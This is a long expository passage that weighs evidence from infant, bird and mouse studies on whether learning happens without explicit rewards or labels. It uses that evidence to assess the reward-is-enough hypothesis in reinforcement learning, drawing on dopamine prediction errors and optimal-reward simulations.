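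Even a real expectation about objects might be inborn rather than learned. Dupoux and colleagues treat surprise at impossible events as learned from observation, whereas Spelke has long argued that infants start with some core knowledge of objects. The best evidence for learning is that expectations change with age. Baillargeon and her colleagues reported in 1992 that infants of about six and a half months looked longer when a box stayed up with only a small part of its base on a platform. Younger infants seemed to think that any contact was enough to hold it up. Still, these experiments support premise 1 less strongly than the study of made-up words, because infants could not have known those words beforehand.

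### Learning by acting

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested whether a surprising event helps infants learn, not just whether they look at it longer. They studied 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a ball roll down a ramp and apparently pass through a solid wall, while others saw the wall stop it. An experimenter then showed the infants that the ball made a particular noise. Those who had seen the ball pass through the wall learned to connect the noise with it, while the others showed no sign of learning this. The surprise didn't help infants learn about a different toy, so it had not just made them more alert.

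Given a choice of toys, infants who had seen a violation mostly explored the object involved, while those who had seen an ordinary event mostly explored a new toy. They also handled the object in ways that suited what they had seen, banging the ball that had passed through a wall and repeatedly dropping a toy car that had seemed to float (Education Week, 2015). A liking for movement can't easily explain that difference in handling. Infants will also investigate an event that is merely unlikely. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a study in which 13-month-olds watched an experimenter draw balls from two boxes that each held many colours. The infants later spent more time reaching into the box that had yielded balls of only one colour.

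Too much surprise can have the opposite effect. In 2012, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of simple visual events, and calculated how predictable each event was from the events the infant had already seen. Their measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of an event's probability. In base 2, an event with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was highly predictable or highly surprising, and paid most attention to events in between, rather like Dember and Earl's rats when shown stripes.

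This result may be compatible with Stahl and Feigenson's, even though a ball passing through a wall is very surprising. One possible reason is that infants already know a lot about solid objects, so they can tell exactly what went wrong, while an improbable item in a meaningless sequence gives them much less to investigate. What an infant finds interesting also changes with what it knows. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, point out that older infants lose interest in rattles because they have learned everything a rattle does. Kidd and her colleagues measured attention rather than learning, though, so their result shows how infants might choose what to learn from, but not how much they learn.

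Infants also choose their own walking practice. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded infants of 12 to 19 months playing freely. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. In *Development (of Walking)*, Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018) report that infants cover the length of about eight American football fields in an hour of walking. Infants seldom walk in a straight line, and 30 to 50 per cent of their walks last no more than three steps.

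Only about 40 per cent of these walks end at a toy, a person or another recognisable destination. In the rest, infants step on the spot or stop in the middle of the room with nothing in reach. Justine Hoch and her colleagues found that infants walk as much in an empty room as in one full of toys. *Increasing the cost of movement*, a conference poster, describes putting 14-month-olds in a snowsuit that added 15 per cent to their weight. Five of the first seven infants made a smaller share of their walks to destinations when wearing it, whereas one might expect a larger share if infants walked mainly to reach things. Seven infants are too few to settle the question.

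Infants do pursue goals, however. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress*, a study that followed infants from sitting to walking, found that they directed more of their behaviour at particular targets as they learned to move around. Crawlers also reach a destination in about half of their bouts of movement, more often than walkers do. An infant can visit more toys than before and still take many walks that reach no destination. Such walks may also be enjoyable in themselves, so the lack of a destination rules out only the reward of reaching one.

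Falling doesn't seem to act as the penalty one might expect if reward drove learning to walk. Infants rarely cry when they fall, and they return to play within two seconds, according to *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024). They move just as much afterwards and don't avoid the place where they fell. Because infants are short, light and slow, a fall involves about 18 times less energy than it would if they had an adult's size and speed. To find out whether a low penalty helps, the researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot on paths that real infants had walked. They ran 12,500 simulations, with penalties for falling ranging from zero to 100 times the standard amount. The robot walked farthest and best with no penalty, and the advantage was larger on paths it hadn't trained on.

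The robot was an RL agent, and it began with a program that could already walk slowly. The researchers removed the punishment for mistakes but still rewarded the robot for walking towards a series of targets. Their result therefore helps explain why infants can fall so often and still learn to walk, but it doesn't show that infants or robots can learn to walk without reward.

Learning to walk also shows that infants' skills don't always carry over to new situations. Experienced crawlers learn to avoid slopes that are too steep for them. When Adolph tested infants who had just started walking, many went straight over the edge of such a slope, and an experimenter had to catch them. Even when she started them on their hands and knees, some stood up and walked over the edge. Months of self-directed practice had taught them which slopes they could crawl down, but they had to learn again which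 ones they could walk down.

### Mobiles, smiles and corrections

Very young infants can learn from rewards. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee, later Rovee-Collier, and David Rovee tied one end of a ribbon to a baby's ankle and the other to a mobile above the cot. The harder the baby kicked, the more the mobile moved. Infants of about ten weeks more than doubled their rate of kicking within minutes. Infants who saw the mobile move just as much, but independently of their kicks, didn't kick more. The first group therefore kicked more because their kicks moved the mobile, not just because the sight of it moving excited them.

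The mobile comes close to an explicit reward, because the experimenters chose the task and controlled what followed each kick. But infants can learn the same way at home without anyone choosing a task. Oudeyer and Smith retell Jean Piaget's observation of a four-month-old who was holding a rattle and moved it by chance. The noise excited the infant into moving more, until it was shaking the rattle on purpose. A supporter of RL can reasonably call the noise a reward, but a supporter of premise 1 can reply that nobody scored the shaking and that the noise was rewarding only because the infant found it interesting.

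In Rovee-Collier's later work, three-month-olds who had learned to kick for one mobile usually didn't kick for a different one the next day, but those who had trained with several mobiles did. Variety has the same effect when there is no reward. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, report that infants tend to apply a pattern broadly if they hear many different examples of it, but not if they hear only a few. This is a reason to doubt that reward by itself makes learning narrow.

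Caregivers also supply rewards, most clearly when infants babble. In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West asked mothers of eight-month-olds to smile, move closer and touch their babies whenever the babies made a sound. Mothers in a control group responded as often, but on a schedule taken from another mother and baby, so the timing was unrelated to their own infant's sounds. Only the first group's sounds became more speech-like. This is close to a textbook reinforcement experiment, and the control group rules out the explanation that attention alone makes babies more talkative.

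In a second study, published in 2008, Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade showed that the content of a reply also matters. Some mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with vowels and others with words made of consonants and vowels. The infants' babbling shifted towards the pattern they heard, provided the replies came straight after their own sounds, though they rarely copied the exact sounds. A spoken reply acts as a reward, as a smile does, but it also gives the infant information about what speech sounds like.

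Social contact can help infants learn even when no particular action brings a response. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had nine-month-old American infants spend 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Afterwards the infants could distinguish Mandarin sounds that other American infants no longer could. Infants who heard the same speakers on video or audio recordings learned nothing measurable. Infants can learn from just hearing two minutes of made-up words, but just hearing Mandarin was evidently not enough for them to learn its sounds. The speaker may have acted as a reward, or may just have held the infants' attention and shown them what the talk was about.

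How much an infant depends on other people varies with the skill. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues point out in *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion* that infants must generate their own walking experience but depend largely on others for language. Adults still have some influence on walking. In the same study, infants moved more with balls and toy strollers than with shape sorters, and least when a caregiver joined them in playing with the shape sorters. Adults can also teach walking by providing practice rather than grading it. Adolph, Hoch and Cole describe African and Caribbean communities where caregivers exercise babies' legs and train them to step, and where infants walk earlier than Western charts predict. In experiments, a few minutes of stepping practice a day also led infants to walk sooner.

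Aslin and Saffran note that parents rarely object when a child makes a grammatical mistake. Roger Brown and his colleagues, who studied recordings of children at home in the 1960s, found that parents responded mainly to whether a statement was true. When a girl called Eve said of her mother, "He a girl," her mother answered, "That's right." If children learned grammar from approval, Eve would have learned from that reply to use the wrong pronoun and leave out the verb.

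### Learning the word "cup"

Parents do correct a child who calls a bowl a cup, and they name things all day, so learning what "cup" means is a harder case for premise 1 than learning grammar. To say whether the name counts as a label, we need to separate the steps in the child's learning.

The child first has to pick out "cup" from a sentence such as "Let's put your cup on the table." Infants can do part of this by tracking syllables, as they did with "bidaku". The child also has to see a cup as a separate object and notice what it has in common with other cups. A child can do this by watching and handling cups, before knowing the word for them.

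Next the child has to connect the word with the object. Suppose a father holds up a cup, waits until his daughter looks at it, then says "cup". The word is a label because he has supplied the correct answer for what she is looking at. But if he says "Let's put your cup on the table" while she is looking at the dog, he hasn't shown her what "cup" refers to, and she might connect it with the dog, the table or the act of putting something down.

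She can narrow this down over several occasions. If she hears "cup" once when a cup and a spoon are in view and again when a cup and a ball are in view, only the cup was there both times. Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested this in 2008 with 12- and 14-month-olds, using six made-up words. They showed the infants two objects at a time while a voice said two of the words. No single scene was labeled to show which word went with which object, but the scenes together contained enough information to work out the pairs. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the object that had appeared most consistently with the word they were hearing.

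Dupoux and colleagues class this as learning from observation, and compare it to AI models that learn from images paired with text. On that view, the word is another part of what the child perceives, and she learns to predict it from the rest of the scene. But the pairing is informative only because people tend to talk about things that are present, so the father helps even when he isn't trying to teach. Researchers have begun to train models on video from children's head cameras to measure how much information such scenes contain.

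Toddlers also make word learning easier for themselves by pointing. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a recent study in which Yu and his colleagues tracked the eyes of parents and toddlers as they read picture books together. A child's pointing did more than a parent's to focus attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant. When the child pointed first, she was already looking at the right picture when she heard its name. She was in effect requesting her own labels, whereas a programmer who labels photographs to train a model chooses which photograph comes next.

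Saying a word can also bring a reward. A thirsty toddler who says "cup" may get a drink, and an adult who says "Yes, that's a cup!" is giving praise. These rewards probably encourage children to talk, but they can't explain how children first come to understand words, because children understand some words before they can say any. In 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley showed pairs of pictures to infants aged six to nine months while a parent named one of the pictures. The infants tended to look at the named food or body part, months before most children say their first word.

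So the naming counts as a label when an adult makes clear which object the word refers to, and otherwise it is only a clue. Children receive some real labels, but they need very few. Yu contrasts the thousands of labelled examples used to train a typical program with a child who plays with a toy police car and then recognises a real one in the street. The amount of direct teaching also varies a good deal. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson reported in 2020 that young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico heard under four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them, but reached the main milestones in their early speech at about the usual ages. This doesn't show that children could learn the word "cup" if no one ever named one, and it is hard to see how they could.

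### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Imitation is another way of learning from other people. In their interview, Patel said that children at first learn by imitation, and Sutton replied, "No, of course not." Patel said that children try to move their mouths the way their mother does, and later say words before they understand them. Sutton asked about the first six months. He accepted that infants may want to make the same sounds as adults, but maintained that nobody supplies the movements that make those sounds. He also claimed that psychologists recognise basic processes for prediction and trial-and-error control, but that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation".

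A baby can hear her mother say "ba" and see her lips close, but can't observe the commands that her mother's brain sends to the muscles. The baby has to find the right commands for her own muscles by trying. Imitation therefore differs from supervised learning, because a demonstration shows the learner what to achieve but not how to do it.

Some of the evidence on early infancy also favours Sutton. Dupoux and colleagues note that children roll and crawl first, so they don't start moving around by copying adults. Infants' earliest sounds don't resemble the speech around them either, and infants with hearing loss also make such sounds. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two or three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue. But in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues reported no reliable copying of any of the 11 gestures and sounds they tried with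 106 infants over their first nine weeks. Meltzoff and others dispute their methods, but newborn imitation is no longer reliable evidence for Patel's view.

The evidence from a few months of age onwards favours Patel, and some of it falls within Sutton's first six months. Kuhl and Meltzoff reported in 1996 that infants of 12 to 20 weeks who watched a woman repeat a vowel began to make sounds more like that vowel. In the same year Rachel Barr, Anne Dowden and Harlene Hayne found that six-month-olds who had watched an adult play with a puppet could reproduce some of the actions a day later, without having practised them. By 14 months infants copy selectively. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed them a woman who switched on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants did the same if her hands had been free, but few did if she had been using them to hold a blanket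 around her, so they seemed to take into account why she had used her head.

Sutton's claim about psychology is therefore too strong. Even chimpanzees imitate. Aslin and Saffran describe young ones that learn to fish for termites with a stick after watching an older one do it. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error and prediction learning. He was more interested in what people share with squirrels, while Patel wanted to know how people came to make semiconductors. Much of their disagreement was about which of these an account of intelligence should explain.

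Trial and error and imitation can also be parts of a single process. Oudeyer and Smith describe a robot model with a simulated vocal tract, which received an intrinsic reward for getting better at predicting the results of its actions. At first it experimented with its own voice and took little notice of others. Once it could make more complex sounds, it learned more from a teacher's sounds and began to imitate them, although nobody had programmed it to make this switch. Infants may not work the same way, but the model shows that imitation can become important later even if early babbling doesn't involve it.

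If Patel is right, imitation somewhat weakens the argument from infants. A toddler who has watched someone open a box knows that it opens, and roughly how, before touching it. An agent that starts from scratch has to discover both through its own attempts, so part of the toddler's advantage comes from the demonstration rather than from learning without reward. This is still a reason to add something to RL, but the addition would be other people's knowledge, which Sutton wants to do without.

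### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1, that infants acquire general abilities without explicit rewards or labels, is false as a claim about everything infants learn. Caregivers' replies shape babbling, and names help children learn words and may help them tell faces apart. The word "general" should also be qualified, because the crawlers' knowledge of slopes helped them little when they began to walk.

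The evidence supports a narrower claim, that infants learn much about speech, objects and their own bodies from experience nobody has labelled or scored, and that the few labels and explicit rewards they receive cover only part of what they learn. The evidence is strongest where the learning is easiest to isolate, as with the made-up words, and weakest for broad abilities such as using language, which no child acquires without other people. The claim also leaves open whether infants find a noisy rattle, a surprising ball or a walk across an empty room rewarding.

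## Whether learning with no visible reward is learning with no reward

A baby who keeps shaking a rattle may be given no reward for it but still find the noise rewarding. The claim that infants learn without reward could therefore mean three things. The weakest version is that nobody outside the infant supplies a reward tied to a task. A stronger version is that the infant has no internal reward signal either, so nothing in the brain scores the shaking. The strongest is that reward has played no part in the infant's history, including the evolution of a liking for noise.

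The infant research mostly supports the modest claim. But premise 4, that infants have no hidden equivalent of reward training, also depends on the claim about what happens inside the infant, which records of looking and walking can't establish.

The usual picture of RL makes it easy to mistake learning with no visible reward for learning with no reward. In that picture, a critic in the environment sends the agent its rewards. Barto points out that in an animal the critic is part of the nervous system, and the "agent" is only the part of the animal that learns from reward. Food is an object in the world, but the animal's brain produces the reward signal when it eats. The signal's strength depends on the animal as well as the food, since milk is more rewarding to a hungry baby than to a full one. All of an animal's reward signals, even those for food, therefore come from inside it, so an observer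 who sees no reward being given can't conclude that there is none.

### How selection for fitness can favour play

If the brain produces its own reward signals, something must have determined what triggers them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) used their optimal reward framework to study how evolution might do this. The framework separates what makes a learner successful from what the learner finds rewarding.

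A fitness function measures a learner's success over its whole life with a single score, such as its number of offspring. The learner never sees that score. It has only a reward function, which scores each moment, and it uses ordinary RL to collect as much reward as it can.

A search then compares many reward functions. It gives one of them to a learner, puts the learner in an environment picked at random from those it might be born into, lets it live out its life and records its fitness. After repeating this in other environments, it takes the average and moves on to the next reward function. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average:

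r* = the reward function r that gives the highest expected F(h)

Here h is the history of a life spent learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. One candidate rewards fitness directly, for example with a point for each birth. Because the search includes that candidate, the best reward function can't do worse, but a different one may do much better.

In one of the simulations, the learner is a bird on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't detect it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. A life lasts 10,000 steps, and fitness is the number of worms eaten. The researchers searched among reward functions of this form:

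reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

The number c counts the steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. If it took the action two steps ago, 1 − 1/c is 0.5, and if it took it 50 steps ago, 0.98. The weight a therefore sets how rewarding it is to eat, and b how rewarding it is to do something the bird has neglected. These were the average results over 200 simulated environments:

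| What the bird finds rewarding | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Both, with the best weights found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned its moves with a model of the grid that ignored where it had already looked. After the bird ate at the end of a corridor, the model kept predicting food there, although the next worm was always somewhere else, so the bird usually got stuck. With the best reward weights, taking an action neglected for 50 steps earned 0.989 × 0.98 = 0.97, while eating added only 0.147. The model was still just as wrong, but the bird now kept searching all three corridors and ate nearly seven times as many worms as the random one.

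The other simulation resembles Tolman and Honzik's experiment with the late-fed rats. An agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, before the prey escaped. For the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life, the boxes held no food. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.5 or 0.3 after eating, depending on how many boxes were open, and −0.05 for being hungry, or −0.01 if a box was half open. Opening a box reduced the penalty for hunger, so the agent kept opening empty boxes. When the food appeared, it had already learned to go to the boxes and open them. Someone who watched the first half of its life without seeing the reward function would have thought it was learning without reward.

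An agent can also play too much. With some reward functions, agents kept the boxes open even longer than they did with the best one, but they didn't stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards make up for a learner's limitations, such as a short life or a poor view of its surroundings. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would most favor a desire to have as many descendants as possible. Since they don't, desires for intermediate things such as food and sex help them reproduce.

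Singh and colleagues conclude from this that intrinsic and extrinsic reward lie on a continuum. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly and childhood play much less directly, but both only make it more likely. On this view, milk and the noise of a rattle differ only in degree as rewards.

The simulations show that selection for fitness can favour a reward for exploring, but not that it did so in human evolution. The researchers included neglected actions in the formula because they expected them to matter, so the search only had to find the right weight. Even so, the continuum changes the argument from infants. A liking for novelty is still useful in many environments, whereas a game score helps in only one game. This narrowness is a better reason for critics of RL to distrust game scores than the fact that they come from outside.

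The strongest claim, that reward played no part even in the learner's history, is hard to defend for any animal. Belikov (2026) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them some kind of intrinsic preferences. But an infant doesn't learn from its reproductive success, because it gets no feedback on how many descendants it will have. In the simulations, the search determined what was worth doing in every environment, such as opening boxes, but each agent still had to learn where its own boxes were. Evolution may therefore have supplied the infant's rewards and left nearly all of the learning to the infant.

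### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Researchers can look in a learner's brain for an internal reward signal. The best-studied candidate involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to influence others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of juice.

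At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment the juice should have come.

Schultz and colleagues explained all three results with a method from RL that Sutton and Barto had developed in the 1980s. On this account the neurons don't report the reward itself. They report the reward prediction error, which is how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected:

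δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the value function, the animal's prediction of future return. V(now) is the prediction the animal held a moment ago, V(next) is its new prediction, r is any reward that has just arrived, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the light comes on at a moment the monkey can't predict. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and let each error change the prediction by half the error.

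- **Trial 1.** The light means nothing yet, so when it comes on δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The prediction attached to the light rises from 0 to 0.5.
- **Trial 2.** The light now brings a surprise of its own, δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice is partly expected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The prediction rises to 0.75.

Half of the response has moved from the juice to the light. After many more trials, the prediction is close to 1, so the light produces an error of about 1 and the juice produces an error of about 0. If the juice then doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in firing.

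An animal can use the same error to correct its prediction and to judge whether its last action turned out better than expected and so is worth repeating. Dopamine seems to matter for learning, because animals given drugs that block it learn more slowly to press a bar for food. But juice and food are explicit rewards, so these experiments couldn't show whether the brain uses the same signal when nobody provides a reward.

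### Young finches practising alone

Zebra finches are a good test because young males teach themselves to sing. Each memorises an adult's song, usually his father's, by about 35 days of age. He then babbles and practises until about 90 days, when his song settles into its adult form. He can practise alone, with no food as a reward for singing well.

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) recorded six young males that they had separated from the colony after the birds memorised the song. They injected a virus that made cells glow in response to dopamine, and used an optical fibre to measure the glow in Area X, the part of the brain's basal ganglia involved in singing. For each attempt at a syllable, they calculated how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the average of the previous 11 attempts.

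The birds sang 25 syllables between them. Compared with its usual level during singing, dopamine rose after the best tenth of each day's attempts for 24 of the syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The change came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. It depended on how the attempt compared with recent ones as well as on how far it was from the goal, which is what the formula for δ predicts. An attempt good enough to raise dopamine in a beginner could therefore lower it a few weeks later.

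Over the next few hundred attempts, the birds' singing moved towards the versions that had come with more dopamine. This suggests that dopamine was guiding the learning, but Kasdin and colleagues say proving this would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables during development.

A companion study in *Nature*, *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), provides some of the missing evidence. Dopamine again followed the quality of the song. When the researchers gave young birds drugs that blocked either dopamine or acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, in the basal ganglia, the birds made less progress. Richard Mooney, who worked on the study, said in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) that learning almost stopped, although the birds kept singing a great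 deal.

Adult birds need the signal too. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that dopamine also rises when a bird begins a sequence of song. When they suppressed it at those moments, the adults' song gradually deteriorated.

So the finches learn from an internal reward signal, with no reward from outside. *Correctness is its own reward* describes how such a learner has to build an internal reward function by comparing what it hears with what it wants to hear. The father contributes a great deal by supplying the model for the comparison, but the young bird has to find the right movements by trying, like a baby copying its mother's sounds.

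A baby's babbling looks a lot like a young finch's, and both species have dopamine and basal ganglia. Researchers can't inject a virus into a healthy baby's brain to check, so for infants this is an argument from analogy. The analogy is fairly good for movement and speech sounds, where the learner can try something and compare the result with a goal. Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, reached a similar conclusion about mice moving freely with no task, which is closer to an infant wandering across an empty room.

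### The song-practice puzzle

Young finches may repeat their song up to 10,000 times a day, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation*. Designing a reward that would make them do this is surprisingly hard. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes asks the reader to imagine designing a bird's brain that already has a mechanism for judging songs. The bird should learn to sing well, but it also has to choose between practising and other activities, such as looking for food.

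Giving more reward for better singing, the obvious design, discourages beginners from practising. Suppose songs score from 0 to 10 and an hour of foraging is worth 3. A beginner whose songs score 1 will go foraging and never improve, while an expert who scores 9 and has little left to learn will sing all day. The opposite design gives 10 minus the score, so that practice is most rewarding for those who need it. The beginner now gets 9 for practising, but that reward would fall as the singing improved.

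Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either, because a bird that improves very slowly would get almost no reward and give up, even though it needs the practice most.

Byrnes solves this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets more reward for better songs, and the part that chooses between practising and foraging gets more reward for practising when the songs are bad. The beginner then gets 9 for choosing to practise, and during practice its voice is still rewarded only for improving the score. When its songs reach 9, practice is worth 1 and it goes foraging. Byrnes believes real birds work this way, and cites a 2011 paper by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

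The 2025 experiments fit part of Byrnes's proposal. Duke Today reports that dopamine began to rise whenever a bird practised, however well it sang, and rose further when it sang well for its age. The general rise might make practice attractive, while the bird might learn what to change from differences in dopamine between attempts. The birds with blocked dopamine or acetylcholine kept singing without improving, which also suggests that wanting to practise and learning from practice depend on different signals. But neither study tested the proposal's distinctive claim, that practice is more rewarding for worse singers.

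Schultz and colleagues had already suggested that a single signal for all kinds of reward might be enough only when an animal has few choices. An animal that can't tell which kind of reward caused the signal might, for example, learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

In another of Byrnes's examples, a man called Ned goes camping, hears something scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose his whole brain then changes to make such a bad experience less likely. He might become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he might also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one. To see accurately, he needs a visual system that learns from something other than how pleasant the results are. Byrnes thinks that the early stages of perception learn by prediction, and that reward plays no direct part.

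### Mice that saw the same walls without water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, tested something close to this. Their mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors, one with a leafy texture on its walls and another with circles. Some mice were thirsty and could get water in only one corridor. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation only there. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but wasn't thirsty and got no water.

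The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. In the thirsty mice, many neurons in its medial areas began to respond differently to the two corridors. Much the same change occurred in the mice that got no water reward, which suggests that it didn't depend on the water. It didn't occur in mice that ran through corridors with plain stripes, so it wasn't just an effect of running or of getting used to the equipment.

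Zhong and colleagues say the changes in the visual cortex were "mostly replicated" without reward. The main exception was a group of neurons in the anterior visual areas whose activity built up as a mouse approached the water and stopped when it arrived. Only the thirsty mice had this signal, which looks like a prediction of reward.

A further experiment showed that what the mice learned without water helped them in a later task. Eleven mice spent ten days running through textured corridors without rewards, then had to learn which one contained water. They began to tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for the water. Seven mice that had seen only stripes and five with no previous experience of the corridors did not do so that day, but all three groups performed well by the fifth. Like Blodgett's rats, the experienced mice had learned something before they had any use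 for it, though the later task again used surroundings they already knew.

This study recorded activity in the visual cortex, not dopamine, so it can't exclude every internal reward. Mice like running, for instance, but they ran in both corridors, and a reward that is the same for leaves and circles contains no information about how the two differ. Such a reward might have kept the mice running or alert, but it is hard to see how it could have made their neurons respond differently to the two textures. The same reasoning applies to the infants who picked out made-up words after two minutes of listening.

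### Whether a prediction error is a reward

A defender of reward could reply that these mice and infants were still learning from errors. If the brain predicts what it will see or hear next and corrects itself when it is wrong, the error may be the hidden reward. The term "reward prediction error" makes this sound plausible, and there is evidence that dopamine responds to surprises unrelated to reward.

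In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues and no food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, every cue produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, but they shrank more for B and D, which the rats could now predict. When the researchers reversed the order, so that B and D came first and the rats could not predict them, the dopamine response to them returned at once. The rats also learned from the pairings. After the researchers paired B with food, rats with normal brain function also began to look for food when they encountered A, which had never been paired with food.

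Dopamine in another part of the striatum seems to have yet another role. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a dopamine signal in mice that reflects how far an action differs from the one the animal usually takes. The signal strengthens habits whether or not they lead to reward, and can't by itself support learning from reward. So dopamine alone isn't proof of a reward. The finches are stronger evidence of one because their dopamine rose for better attempts and fell for worse ones, and their singing then shifted toward the attempts that had raised it.

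A prediction error in self-supervised learning also contains more information than a reward, which only scores an attempt. Suppose a program predicts that two pixels in the next frame of a video will have brightness 0.2 and 0.9, and they turn out to be 0.5 and 0.4. The errors are +0.3 and −0.5, so the first prediction should have been higher and the second lower. A critic might instead add up the squares of the errors and report the negative of the total, −(0.09 + 0.25) = −0.34. With only that score, the program would have to try different predictions to find out which to raise and which to lower. This would be impractically slow for the millions of pixels in a real video.

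An agent acts to get more reward, whereas a program that learns only by prediction adjusts its predictions and doesn't try to control what it sees next. Some kinds of artificial curiosity turn prediction error into a reward by making the agent seek it out. The world model then learns to reduce the error, while the policy learns to choose actions that lead to situations where it is large. The error is a reward for the policy but not for the world model, so whether an error counts as a reward depends on how the learner uses it.

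Infants may use prediction errors in both ways. In Stahl and Feigenson's study, surprise affected what infants did with the ball. The infants who listened to made-up words learned even though they couldn't change what they heard next.

### If every learning signal is a reward

Someone could define "reward" as anything that drives learning. Infants would then have rewards whenever they learn. Premise 1 would still hold as worded, because it excludes only explicit rewards, but it would be false if it meant that infants learn without rewards of any kind. Premise 4 would fail, because every infant would have a hidden equivalent of reward training.

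Calling every learning signal a reward wouldn't help the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because the hypothesis would then mean only that learning signals are enough for learning. A language model trained only to predict the next word would count as a success for reward, and so would a program trained entirely on labels. No experiment could count against the hypothesis, and it wouldn't help designers decide what to build. Counting natural selection as reward has a similar effect, because then the existence of humans is enough to prove the hypothesis, as Byrnes points out.

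The hypothesis is worth arguing about only if "reward" means something narrower, such as a score for the learner's actions that leads it to act in ways that raise the score. By that definition, the mice that learned to tell leaves from circles and the infants who found words in a stream of syllables are good evidence of learning that doesn't come from reward. But critics also have to accept that, by the same definition, the finches were learning from reward while they practised alone, and a baby who babbles in an empty room may be too.

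## Why learning from reward alone is slow and can keep little that is reusable

Premise 3 holds that an agent learns slowly from a specified reward and that what it learns transfers poorly. This could be true even if a baby who babbles in an empty room is learning from reward. Critics give four main reasons for the premise: a reward contains little information, an agent that starts from scratch may hardly ever earn one, the agent has no need to learn anything that doesn't affect its reward, and nobody can write down a reward for most everyday abilities.

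### How much a reward can teach

Suppose an agent attempts a task and finds out only whether it passed or failed. Surprisal, which Kidd and her colleagues used to study infants' attention, also measures how much information a result provides. If the agent passes half the time, either result has a surprisal of 1, so each attempt provides one bit. If it rarely passes, a pass provides more information, but most attempts end in a failure that the agent could have expected. The average over the two results is the entropy, where p is the probability of passing:

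H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a pass provides 9.97 bits of information and a failure provides 0.00144 bits. The average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144 = 0.0114 bits per attempt. If someone told the agent the correct answer instead, it would get 9.97 bits every time, nearly 900 times as much. A pass-or-fail reward can average at most one bit per attempt, and only when half of attempts succeed. An agent that almost always succeeds therefore also learns little from its results.

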